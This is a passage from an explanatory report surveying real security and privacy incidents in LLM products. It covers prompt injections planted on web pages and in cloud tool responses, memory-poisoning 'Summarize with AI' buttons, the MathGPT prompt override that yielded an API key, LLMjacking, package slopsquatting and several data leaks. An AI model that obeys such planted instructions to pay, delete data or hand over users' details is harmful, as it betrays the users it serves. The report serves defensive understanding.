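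The prompts were also repetitive. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and most used a blunt command to ignore earlier instructions. That may partly reflect the method, because a search for known phrases would miss an instruction written as ordinary prose. The prompts rarely worked in the group's own trials. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models given plain text.

### Whether the attacks are increasing

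To measure change over time, Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive for well-known phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each match was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of what Google found was pranks, advertising, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep agents away. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and at least one was visibly an experiment. Google found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

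The 32% figure is difficult to interpret because Google gives no absolute numbers. A rise from 50 cases to 66 and a rise from 5,000 to 6,600 would both be 32%. Khodayari and colleagues' count suggests that there were few serious attempts at theft, and a 32% rise from 13 would bring the total only to 17. But the two counts don't measure the same thing, because Google's malicious category is broader and includes commands to delete the user's files. The archive also changes from month to month, and three months is a short period for a trend. Google gives a plausible reason to expect more attacks, which is that agents can now do more when an attacker takes control of them, and attackers can automate their work.

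In December 2025, Unit 42 found a page selling dubious "military glasses" with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Some of the text was too small to see, some was the same colour as the background, and some appeared only after the page had loaded. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported case of planted instructions aimed at an automated ad checker, but it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attempt succeeded.

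Its report then describes twelve more cases. Four were attempts to get an agent to pay for a subscription, make a donation, buy a pair of running shoes, or transfer $5,000 through PayPal. Two contained destructive commands, including one to delete a database. The other six promoted a fake betting site, asked for company contact details, praised a job candidate, demanded positive reviews of a spa, asked for nonsense, and told the model to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

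Unit 42 rates each case by what the attacker intended, because it had little information about which attacks succeeded. The order to delete a database is therefore rated "critical", although it is a line of text on a small website and can do nothing unless an agent with access to a database follows it. Across Unit 42's data, requests for irrelevant output were the most common type at 28.6%, and data destruction came second at 14.2%. The report does not give the total behind these percentages. The data come from the company's own monitoring, and the company sells protection against these attacks. That is a reason to look at the cases individually rather than rely on the labels, though it doesn't make the cases false.

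Other criminals have also manipulated search rankings to help agents find their pages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler documented two such campaigns. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both put their instructions in parts of the page that people couldn't see.

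### Ordinary companies as attackers

Microsoft's security researchers found that many of the people planting instructions were marketers. Some websites have buttons that offer to summarise an article with an AI assistant. According to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*, these buttons open the assistant with a request already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the text may include an instruction to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant saves this instruction to its memory, it can affect later conversations on other subjects. Greshake and colleagues had shown in 2023 that planted text could persist in a model's notes, and by 2026 companies could install a ready-made website tool that tried to do this.

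Over 60 days, Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, including one that sold security products, in 14 industries, among them finance, healthcare and law. The prompts targeted Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, with varying success, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the previously reported behaviour. Microsoft counted attempts, not how many users clicked the buttons or how many assistants saved the instruction. Its example of an executive who signs a multimillion-dollar contract on a manipulated recommendation is hypothetical, but a real case would be hard to detect because a biased recommendation looks much like an honest one.

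These measurements could miss many injections. Common Crawl doesn't collect private email, calendars or company documents, which were the routes for EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Gemini flaw. It also leaves out most social media. Public websites can also send different content to different visitors. Paul's trap for Claude appeared only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so an ordinary crawler would have received a harmless page. The counts are good evidence that crude injections are common and aimed mostly at crawlers, but much weaker evidence of how often a careful attacker targets one company.

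A case from December 2026 shows how a large company could plant instructions where no web search would find them. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer in China was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool through an AI agent. After about an hour, ordinary requests began to fail. Some returned a long block of English text addressed to the agent, with a request for the computer's login name and public internet address, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools. The cloud service needed none of this to answer his requests.

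The developer sent nothing and checked where the text came from. It arrived over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. It appeared only when the request carried the tool's exact identifying string, and a small change to that string produced ordinary error messages. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but Alibaba Cloud confirmed it. The company said the text was a security measure to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from normal use, and that rapid requests from an agent had triggered it. That doesn't fully explain why the developer could later trigger it with a single request. The company said it would no longer send such countermeasures as prompts.

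There is no evidence that any agent sent the data, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. If any agent handed it over, the episode was a security incident rather than a near miss, and the affected customers may not know, because their agents would have answered without asking them.

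## Faults in the surrounding software and stolen access

Planted instructions work only if a model follows them, but many early incidents did not depend on the model. ChatGPT had such an incident within four months of its launch.

### The ChatGPT leak of 20 March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other users' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the problem to redis-py, a free software library that connected its servers to a cache. A cache is a fast store of recently used data, so the servers don't have to search the main database for every request.

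OpenAI explained that week that its servers kept a shared pool of open connections to the cache. Each request borrowed a connection, sent a query, read the next reply on it, and returned the connection to the pool. This works as long as every request reads its own reply.

Suppose Alice's browser requests her list of conversations. The server sends the query to the cache, then cancels the request before reading the reply. The connection returns to the pool with Alice's list still unread. The server then reuses that connection for a request from Ben. It sends his query and reads the first reply in the queue, which is Alice's list. Ben has logged in as himself and done nothing unusual, and the model is not involved.

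Most mix-ups of this sort only produced an error, and the user had to try again. A leftover reply leaked data only if it was the type the next request expected, as when both users wanted a list of titles. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a surge in cancelled requests, which made such leaks more likely.

The same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included the subscriber's name, email and payment address, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of the card, but never the full card number. Another subscriber could see them only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or visiting the subscription management page between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. OpenAI therefore believed that other people had seen very few subscribers' details. It gave no count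 of the users whose conversation titles had appeared on other people's screens, although a title can reveal more than four digits of a card number.

After the incident, which involved no attacker, OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch. It also added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it, which should catch a misdirected reply whatever the cause. It searched its logs to identify the people affected, notified them, and restored everyone's chat history except for a few hours.

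### The Italian order and the fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading about the leak in the press. On 30 March it issued an emergency order restricting ChatGPT's use of personal data from people in Italy. Liguori and Foco (2023), two lawyers who summarised the order, mention the leak and the wide media coverage of ChatGPT in the preceding months as its background. OpenAI responded by withdrawing ChatGPT from Italy (WilmerHale, *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT*, 2023). The withdrawal lasted far longer than the interruption caused by the bug.

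On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. They covered privacy notices, the legal basis for training on personal data, ways for people to object or have errors corrected, age checks and a public information campaign. None concerned the cache or the security of OpenAI's servers. The leak had drawn the regulator's attention to ChatGPT, but most of its objections were to how the product normally worked.

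Much later, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) ordered OpenAI to pay a €15 million fine and run a six-month information campaign. Only one of the violations it listed concerned the leak, and that was a failure to report it. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally requires a company to notify the competent authority of a breach within 72 hours. OpenAI had emailed everyone potentially affected, including 440 people in Italy, but the Garante had received no notification.

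OpenAI replied that it had notified the Irish authority on 23 March 2023, in time and with a breakdown by country, and had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would inform the other authorities. At the time, OpenAI was setting up an Irish subsidiary, which would normally make the Irish authority its lead regulator, but the subsidiary did not exist until 24 March. In the Garante's view, OpenAI had no base in the EU on the day of the leak, so it had to notify the Italian authority too.

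No court has settled that question. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the civil court in Rome, annulled the whole decision because the Garante had no power to make it. The judge held that the Garante had been entitled to open the case but should have passed it to Ireland once the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's subsidiary on 15 February 2024, about nine months before the fine. The Garante had argued that it could still rule on violations completed before the recognition. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

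In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the allegations to go to the Irish regulator, presumably including the one about the unreported leak. The original decision disappeared from the Garante's website after the Rome court suspended it in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

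### Private stories on AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, had a more serious exposure two years before ChatGPT's, but far fewer people heard of it. Players typed what their character did, the model continued the story, and the game saved the result. Many players never published their stories and assumed they were private.

In April 2021 an engineer found that other people could read players' unpublished stories in the game AI Dungeon. A program that called the servers' function for voting on a story could get back the full story and its author's username. The stories were numbered consecutively, so a program could fetch them one after another by counting upwards. The *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021), the engineer's own account, puts the speed at about 1,000 requests a minute, with no limit or alarm to stop it. Stories going back to December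 2019 were at risk. The engineer estimated that the game held about 50 million stories, which one person could have copied in about five weeks at that rate.

The engineer collected all 343,000 stories created over four days and analysed a sample of 188,000. Of these, at least 46% contained material unsuitable for work and 31% were sexually explicit. The engineer pointed out that a thief with this data would have had the same opportunities for blackmail as someone who had hacked an adult website. The engineer published only counts of common phrases and reported deleting the stories.

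The same engineer had found this flaw once before. Latitude, the company behind the game, had fixed it after the first report, but it came back. The engineer decided that keeping the first report private had been a mistake, and this time also told the public once Latitude had fixed the flaw again. Latitude switched off voting, commenting and several other functions, and planned more security testing.

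Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* states that, to the company's knowledge, only this person used the flaw to take data, and admits that the company "took too long to disclose the incident". Gizmodo Australia reported that Latitude acknowledged the exposure nearly six months later. OpenAI, by comparison, published its account in the same week as its leak.

The exposure also competed for attention with another privacy story about the same game. The day before the engineer's report came out, Latitude had introduced a filter for inappropriate content, and players learned that staff might read private stories it flagged. Vice covered this in *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*. A month later, about 100 passages from players' stories appeared on the message board 4chan, according to Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident*. The passages came from a contractor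 for one of Latitude's technology partners and were unrelated to the voting function, but Latitude writes that people often confuse the two events.

AI Dungeon's flaw was worse than ChatGPT's in one important way, because anyone who understood it could have gone through the whole collection of stories. The ChatGPT bug exposed leftover data at random, so nobody could use it to look up a particular person. The AI Dungeon flaw caused little trouble mainly because, as far as Latitude knows, the person who found it did not want to use the stories against the people who wrote them.

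In a further breach in August 2022, several people got into Latitude's cloud storage and took 54 minutes' worth of requests to the model from December 2021. Latitude's *Unauthorized Access of S3 Buckets on August 15, 2022* describes them as cooperative and apologetic, and reports that they quickly confirmed deleting the data. Latitude then stopped storing such requests unless the user agreed. That seems a better remedy than tighter access controls alone, because a later intruder can't steal text that the company no longer holds.

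Open databases are still a problem, and the systems behind them can now do more. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reports a misconfiguration that could let an outsider post as any agent on Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages to each other. A similar lapse at AI Dungeon had let outsiders read what people had written.

### Model servers open to the internet

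Many organisations and hobbyists run a language model on their own computers, using free software such as Ollama, instead of renting one from a company like OpenAI. Some of these computers accept connections from anywhere on the internet, though their owners may never have thought of themselves as running a public service.

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, counted publicly reachable LLM services using FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems. They searched for the page titles, standard replies and port numbers typical of 15 popular software frameworks. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, nearly half of which ran Ollama.

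That total somewhat overstates the number of LLM services. It includes 24,531 Jupyter servers, which people use for all kinds of programming, and 4,526 servers built with FastAPI, a general tool for web services. Without these, about 291,000 remain. The entries also don't each represent a separate operator, since more than 6,000 of them shared a single domain name and two internet addresses.

The researchers then drew a sample for each framework and sent requests without a password. Of the 384 Ollama servers sampled, 309 (80%) answered, compared with 2 of 381 for Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama. The function for generating text responded on 57% of the Ollama servers, and the function for deleting a model responded on 28%. A response shows that the function was reachable, but doesn't always mean that the command would have worked.

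*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 529 published vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects used to build LLM products. It classes 81.5% as traditional software flaws, such as faulty access control. Only 4.5% arose because software used a model's output without checking it.

Of the 529 vulnerabilities, 233 could be exploited remotely, and these affected 21 projects. The researchers used FOFA to find 353,211 services running these projects, of which 63,243 responded. They compared each service's version number with the versions listed as vulnerable in published warnings, and on that basis counted 28,870 services, or 45.6% of those that responded, with at least one remotely exploitable vulnerability. Over 90% of these ran Ollama, Open WebUI or Dify.

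The vulnerable services make up only about 8% of everything FOFA listed, so the choice of denominator matters. A version number is also indirect evidence, because an administrator may have fixed the flaw without changing the number, or switched off the part of the program that contains it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their matching can err in both directions. A fully updated server without a password would also pass a version check, although any stranger could use it.

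The two studies also differ on what share of listed servers were running. Four in five of the Ollama servers that Hou and colleagues sampled replied, but only about 8% of those Wang and colleagues sampled did. Both groups used the same search engine, so part of the gap may come from how old its entries were when each group tested them. Multiplying either rate by the total number of Ollama servers would give a very unreliable estimate.

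Both studies counted open servers, but neither looked for intruders, so their counts don't show how many servers were broken into. Some owners may have left a server open on purpose, and some of the servers may be decoys that researchers run to attract attackers. Evidence of a security incident would have to come from the server itself, such as requests its owner can't account for or a model that has vanished. Most owners of a home server probably don't keep such records, so a low number of reported intrusions doesn't show that intrusions are rare.

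### Stolen passwords and keys

An outsider with a customer's password can enter the account without exploiting a flaw in the product. One common source of stolen passwords is malware that copies those saved in a victim's browser and sends them to criminals, who sell the collected logs. In 2023 the security company Group-IB reported finding ChatGPT passwords in such logs. The theft happens on customers' computers, so it is not evidence of a breach at OpenAI. But ChatGPT stores past conversations, so a buyer who logs in can read them.

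Businesses usually access a model with a key, a long string of characters that their software sends with each request. The provider charges whoever owns the key. In May 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig described attackers who stole cloud credentials to run models at the owner's expense, and named the practice LLMjacking. The attackers had broken in through a web server running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. That version had a flaw catalogued in 2021. They then tried to use Claude models through the victim's cloud account. Sysdig also found signs of a relay server, which would have let the attackers sell access to others without handing over the credentials.

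Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) described how such attackers used the models. About 95% of the prompts it analysed were for role play, mostly sexual. One user was a student at a Russian university who wanted help with a project on chatbots and could not easily buy access because of sanctions. Some attackers had become bolder, switching on models that the account's owner had never enabled or turning off the logs that would have recorded their prompts.

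Sysdig also reported that requests rose tenfold in July 2024. Much of the increase came from two bursts. Of just over 85,000 requests it detected on Amazon's Bedrock service, 61,000 came within three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 on 24 July. These figures show how fast a thief can use up someone else's money, but they are weak evidence of how common the practice is, because they come from the monitoring of a single company that sells cloud security.

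### One account holder's bill

The sums people usually quote for LLMjacking are estimates of what a victim could lose if nobody noticed. Sysdig first estimated over $46,000 a day, then over $100,000 for a more expensive model, Claude 3 Opus. There is at least one report of an actual debt. The trade publication MSSP Alert writes that one attack left a victim owing $30,000 after three hours.

That is $10,000 an hour, or $240,000 a day, so Sysdig's higher estimate does not look exaggerated for a short burst. The daily figure is also far more than the $259 a day that free use of Parea's model might have cost its operator. Someone getting free answers from a product can use only what it offers, while a thief with cloud credentials can choose the most expensive model and send requests as fast as the account allows.

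One customer was charged the whole $30,000. The model worked normally, the cloud provider had a charge to collect, and other customers had no reason to notice. Even a hundred such thefts would total $3 million spread over a hundred accounts, without interrupting any service. The provider might have waived the charge as fraudulent, but it would then have borne the cost itself, and the incident would have attracted even less attention. Stolen access can affect more customers when one company holds credentials for many customers' systems, as in the 2025 theft of access tokens from the Salesloft Drift chat product.

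In 2025 Microsoft pursued legal action against a network it calls Storm-2139, which it accused of using stolen customer credentials to access its AI services and reselling that access. A case like this can shut down one reseller, but it doesn't invalidate keys that other criminals already hold. Account owners have to revoke those keys themselves, and they often learn of the theft only from the bill.

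## Model output acted on without checks

In early 2023, a public web app called MathGPT exposed its GPT-3 API key because its server ran whatever code the model wrote.

The common fault behind this leak is that a program or a person treats generated text as if it came from a trusted source. The text may be code that a server runs, the name of a software package that a programmer installs, or a few insecure lines of code that end up in a finished product.

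### Generated code that runs on a server

MathGPT answered maths questions typed in ordinary language. Models of the time were poor at exact arithmetic but better at writing a program to do it, so MathGPT used GPT-3 to turn each question into Python code. MathGPT then ran the code on its server and showed the user the code and the answer.

AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, describes how a user tried several ways to override MathGPT's prompt until GPT-3 wrote code that had nothing to do with maths. When the server ran the code, he obtained the app's API key and the server's environment variables, which are settings that programs read from the computer they run on. He also carried out a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable. He could have used the key to exhaust the app's budget for model requests, but instead he told the MathGPT team and Streamlit, which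 hosted the app. They replaced the key and began filtering some prompts.

PromptRiskDB's *Achieving Code Execution in MathGPT via Prompt Injection* classifies the case as an exercise and identifies the user as Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp. It was also a security incident, since an outsider read a secret key from a live product, but there is no sign that anyone lost money. Replacing the key made his copy useless. The prompt filter was a weaker fix because an attacker can reword the prompt.

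The damage depends on what else the server can reach. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a hypothetical maths app of the same design with a database attached. An attacker could get the model to write code that encrypts that app's database or sends back its contents.

Developers could also get MathGPT's design ready-made from LangChain, a popular framework for building LLM products. Its maths component, LLMMathChain, had the same kind of flaw (CVE-2023-29374). *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses this flaw as an example of generated text reaching a part of the program that executes it. Other LangChain functions, which let users ask questions about a spreadsheet or table, also ran the model's code without checking it. A flaw in a framework function can affect every product that uses it.

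### How many products had the flaw

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023) introduces LLMSmith, a tool that Liu, Deng and colleagues built to search for this flaw. They are a different team from the one behind HouYi. LLMSmith traces calls in a framework's source code from the functions developers use to functions that execute code.

LLMSmith found 51 such chains in 11 frameworks, and the researchers identified 20 vulnerabilities from them. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's computer, and one allowed reading and writing files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17, and 13 CVEs resulted. Four of the LangChain functions that ran generated code unchecked had vulnerabilities rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Some texts give lower totals because they rely on an earlier stage of the work. *A Survey on Large Language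 Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023), for example, reports 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks.

The group then searched GitHub for projects that used six of the vulnerable functions, and app markets for products with similar descriptions, and found 51 live apps to attack. It succeeded against 17, running code on 16 and performing SQL injection on one. It could take full control of the server on 14, and could gain administrator rights on four of those.

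The researchers looked for apps likely to have the flaw, so the one-in-three figure is not an estimate for LLM products in general. Only 20 of the 51 apps showed signs of being able to run code, but 16 of those 20 let the researchers run their own. Many of the other apps were broken or couldn't run code. The attacks worked on 14 of the 24 apps with public source code, but on only three of the 27 without it.

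The defences varied a lot:

- **Restricting the code.** PandasAI, a framework for asking questions about data, limited which keywords and functions the generated code could use. The researchers got around the limits.
- **Isolating the code.** Auto-GPT, an early agent, ran code in a container, an environment separated from the rest of the computer. LLMSmith found no exploitable flaw there, although other researchers had earlier found a way out of the container.
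- **Running the code elsewhere.** Two apps ran it in the visitor's own browser, so an attacker could only harm their own computer. This removes the danger to the server, but the first visit can be very slow and fewer software libraries are available.

The flaw has persisted. In 2025, a function in the Langroid framework was found to evaluate an expression that an attacker could make the model write (CVE-2025-46725). LLMSmith had already found unchecked code execution in another part of the framework.

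Ma and colleagues reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components and found only 41 in which the attack had to pass through a model. In 20 of these, the software executed code or expressions generated by the model, and in another seven it ran generated database queries. Wang and colleagues traced 24 flaws to unchecked output. Code injection was also the largest group there, with 11 cases, followed by SQL injection with five.

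These are small shares of all the flaws, but just over half of the 41 were rated critical, which is unsurprising because running arbitrary code is close to the worst thing a flaw can allow. Ma and colleagues also tested whether coding agents could repair such vulnerabilities, using 20 combinations of agent and model. In their analysis of the failures, an average of 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. Passing both is hard in a product like MathGPT because running the model's code is the feature, so simply blocking it would break the product.

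### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers also act on generated text, often by installing packages that a model recommends. A package is reusable software that programmers can install with one command from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Sometimes a model recommends a package that does not exist. The installation then fails, which is a nuisance but does no harm.

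An attacker can ask models programming questions, note the package names they invent, and register malicious software under one of those names. The next programmer who gets the same suggestion and installs the package will see a normal installation and run the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attacker needs no contact with the victim or access to the model's operator. Anyone with an email address can register a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads.

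The attack depends on models repeating the same mistake. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 16 models and 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

The group also took 500 prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each another ten times. According to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), 43% of the invented packages reappeared in all ten runs. An attacker could find these names with very few queries. Most names would fool only some programmers, however, because 81% were each produced by only one model.

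In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how security researcher Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and noticed that they repeatedly recommended a package called "huggingface-cli". The real tool had a slightly different name. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months.

The 30,000 downloads show how far a malicious package might have spread, but not how many people a model misled. Download counts include downloads by automated systems, and some programmers may have guessed the name themselves. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation told The Register, in a comment reposted in Conffab's *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything*, that without more openness from model providers it is "difficult, and likely impossible" to count installations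 caused by invented names.

### What happens to the invented names

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated Spracklen's test in April 2026, using the same prompts on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. The best commercial model of 2024 had scored 3.59%, so the best result had improved little, if at all. The gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, but the only open model in the new test was DeepSeek's large one.

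Smaller open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models, including some small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and reports that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Giving the models retrieved information before they answered lowered this to 11.5%, but some other methods raised it.

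These percentages depend on how researchers check the names. Churilov's first versions gave rates about a quarter higher, partly because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code that uses it, and his program had counted some of the names used in code as invented. He later checked every candidate against the live registries. Spracklen's figures were not checked this way, so the comparison with 2024 is approximate.

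All five models had 104 invented names in common. These names are the most useful to an attacker, who could reach users of several products by registering one, although the registries' rules would block some of them. Just over half of the names differed from a real package's name by one character.

Churilov then checked whether anyone had registered the 2,282 names that at least one model had invented. Within about six months, 25 of them, or 1.1%, had been registered. One carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. His list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, but those names were registered no more often than the others. The comparison was small, so it could have missed anything short of a large increase.

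The malware is evidence that a criminal registered a name that models invent, but not that the criminal got it from a model. The criminal could instead have chosen it to exploit typing mistakes, a much older trick. Churilov does not report a victim. He also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before his test. Some models may have learned these names from the malicious packages or from pages that mentioned them.

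Checking that a package exists before installing it catches a name the model made up, unless an attacker has registered that name. A programmer or an agent therefore also has to check who published the package, how long it has been available and what it contains.

### Insecure code that looks finished

Even when a model recommends real packages and writes code that works, the code can contain a security flaw. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that finds a customer by name. The assistant writes one that inserts the name directly into an SQL query. The programmer tests it with a few ordinary names, gets the right customers and puts the function into use. A year later, a visitor types a fragment of SQL into the search box and downloads the whole customer list.

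Pearce and colleagues, whose early work Churilov cites, showed this pattern of vulnerable suggestions in GitHub Copilot. Programmers were making the same mistake decades before Copilot, but now they may accept the code without having thought through how it works.

By the time someone exploits the vulnerable line, investigators usually find it hard to tell whether a programmer typed it or accepted it from an assistant, because the finished program looks the same either way. They will mainly want to repair the program, and would probably record an SQL injection in the customer search without mentioning an assistant. Incidents caused by generated code are therefore difficult to count, even when they are public.

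### Old weaknesses in new products

Unchecked model output leads to programming faults that security specialists already know. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned LLM-related components. These advisories are public warnings about flaws in open-source software, and they classify the flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

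| Weakness | What goes wrong | Advisories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code injection | The program runs code that an attacker has influenced | 24 |
| Command injection | An attacker's text becomes part of a command | 22 |
| Unsafe deserialization | Loading a stored file or message can run code hidden in it | 22 |
| Operating system command injection | An attacker's text becomes a command to the computer itself | 19 |
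| Cross-site scripting | A web page runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser | 19 |
| SQL injection | An attacker's text becomes part of a database query | 11 |

The researchers found no new class of weakness specific to LLMs. This is partly expected, because people who file advisories choose from an existing catalogue and would probably put an unfamiliar fault under the nearest heading. The advisories also have no field for whether a model was involved, so the researchers read a random sample of 100. Twelve involved unsafe handling of a model's output, and ten of those also involved prompt injection. Typically, an attacker's prompt influences what the model writes for a tool, and the tool passes that text on, unchecked, as a command.

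The sample covers flaws in software built around models and excludes flaws in code that models wrote for other software. Many of these flaws have little to do with generated text, such as missing passwords on a server. Even so, the sample suggests that operators can use more of older security practice than the problem of prompt injection might imply, because the software that receives a model's output can still separate commands from data. For example, if a model only supplies the customer name for a search, a parameterised query will treat that name as data even if an attacker controls what the model writes.

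If the model writes the whole query, there is no fixed command to protect, so the operator has to restrict the database account's permissions instead. Operators of products that run generated code similarly have to run it in an isolated environment with no keys, no access to other customers' data, and a limit on each request's computing time.

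## Confidential data in prompts and training sets

Isolating generated code protects an operator's keys and databases, but not the confidential text that a user has put in the prompt. That text can leak without a break-in if users give it to a company that has no right to it or publish it by accident. If a company trains a model on private text, the model may also repeat some of it to strangers.

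### What Samsung's engineers pasted

In March 2023, Samsung's semiconductor division began letting employees use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, three of them had entered confidential material, according to the Korean business magazine Economist Korea. One pasted source code from a faulty program that handled measurements from chip production, and asked for a fix. Another entered code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to improve it. The third turned a recording of an internal meeting into text and asked ChatGPT to write the minutes.

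Samsung responded by limiting each prompt to 1,024 bytes, or roughly 1,000 characters of code. This made it hard to paste a whole program or meeting transcript, but a password still fit. In May, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks. In a memo, Samsung warned staff that data on outside servers was hard to retrieve and delete, and might reach other users.

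The first of these problems already existed, because OpenAI had the text. There is no public evidence of the second. The employees broke Samsung's confidentiality, but ChatGPT did what they asked, so this was not a security incident in the product. Samsung still had some reason to worry about where the text would go next, because at the time OpenAI could use ChatGPT conversations for training unless the user had opted out.

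Employers often can't see what their staff send to AI apps. TechRadar's *I’m a cybersecurity professional*, an opinion piece by a director at the password company LastPass, cites a study by the security company Harmonic in which 45.4% of companies' sensitive submissions came from personal accounts. An employer generally can't access these accounts, and any terms it has negotiated with the provider for its business accounts don't cover them.

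### From the provider to a third party

Once a provider has the text, other people can obtain it through a stolen password or a server fault like ChatGPT's cache bug. A court can also order the provider to disclose it. In early 2026, a US federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations suing it over copyright.

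Some third parties copy users' text before it reaches the provider. Tech Newsday's *Malicious browser extensions are harvesting ChatGPT conversations at massive scale* describes how browser extensions collect chats. The security company Secure Annex found that some legitimate extensions do this too, under terms of service that few users are likely to have read.

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users made some of their own private conversations public. They could create a web link to a conversation, for example to show it to a colleague. The sharing window had a checkbox that made the conversation "discoverable", with a note in smaller type that it could then appear in web searches. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that Google had indexed nearly 4,500 shared conversations. The pages did not show the user's account name, but some people had typed in enough about their health, work or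 family to identify themselves.

OpenAI then removed the checkbox, which it called a short-lived experiment, but kept the links. TechRound reported incorrectly that it had retired the whole sharing feature. OpenAI also worked with search engines to remove the pages from their results. That doesn't delete copies made elsewhere, and according to a report in the AI Incident Database, web archives can keep a shared conversation permanently.

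These users had at least ticked a box, whereas the share button in xAI's Grok published a conversation as a web page without warning users that it would be searchable. In August 2025, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Both products worked as their makers had designed them, so there was no flaw for an outsider to exploit. The companies wrongly assumed that people who share a link with one person understand that they are publishing a web page.

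### Lee Luda and the lovers' messages

The chatbot Lee Luda had already exposed private messages through its answers. Scatter Lab, a company in Seoul, released it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. It had the persona of a 20-year-old student, and some 750,000 people talked to it in about three weeks.

The chatbot Luda's messages sounded natural because real people had written them. Its developer, Scatter Lab, also ran the apps Text At and Science of Love, to which users submitted their conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk to have their relationships analyzed. The company trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users, then put about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties into a database of replies. When someone wrote to Luda, the model picked a suitable sentence from the database and sent it.

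This design made leaks much more likely than in a product that composes its own text. If a stored sentence contained a friend's name or part of an address, Luda could send it to a stranger word for word. Users soon noticed names and addresses in its replies. Luda also made hostile remarks about lesbians and disabled people, which caused much of the public anger. Scatter Lab withdrew Luda in January 2021.

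In April, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,000. Scatter Lab argued that users had agreed to let it use their data to develop new services. The commission found that people who wanted their relationship analysed could not have expected their messages to be used in a chatbot. It also found that Scatter Lab had not removed or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses before training. The other people in those conversations may never have used the apps.

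The commission also found that Scatter Lab had exposed messages outside the chatbot's answers. Since October 2019, the company had kept 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences and one of its models on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sentences included 22 first names and 34 place names. The total penalty came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages Scatter Lab had used.

### Getting training text out of ChatGPT

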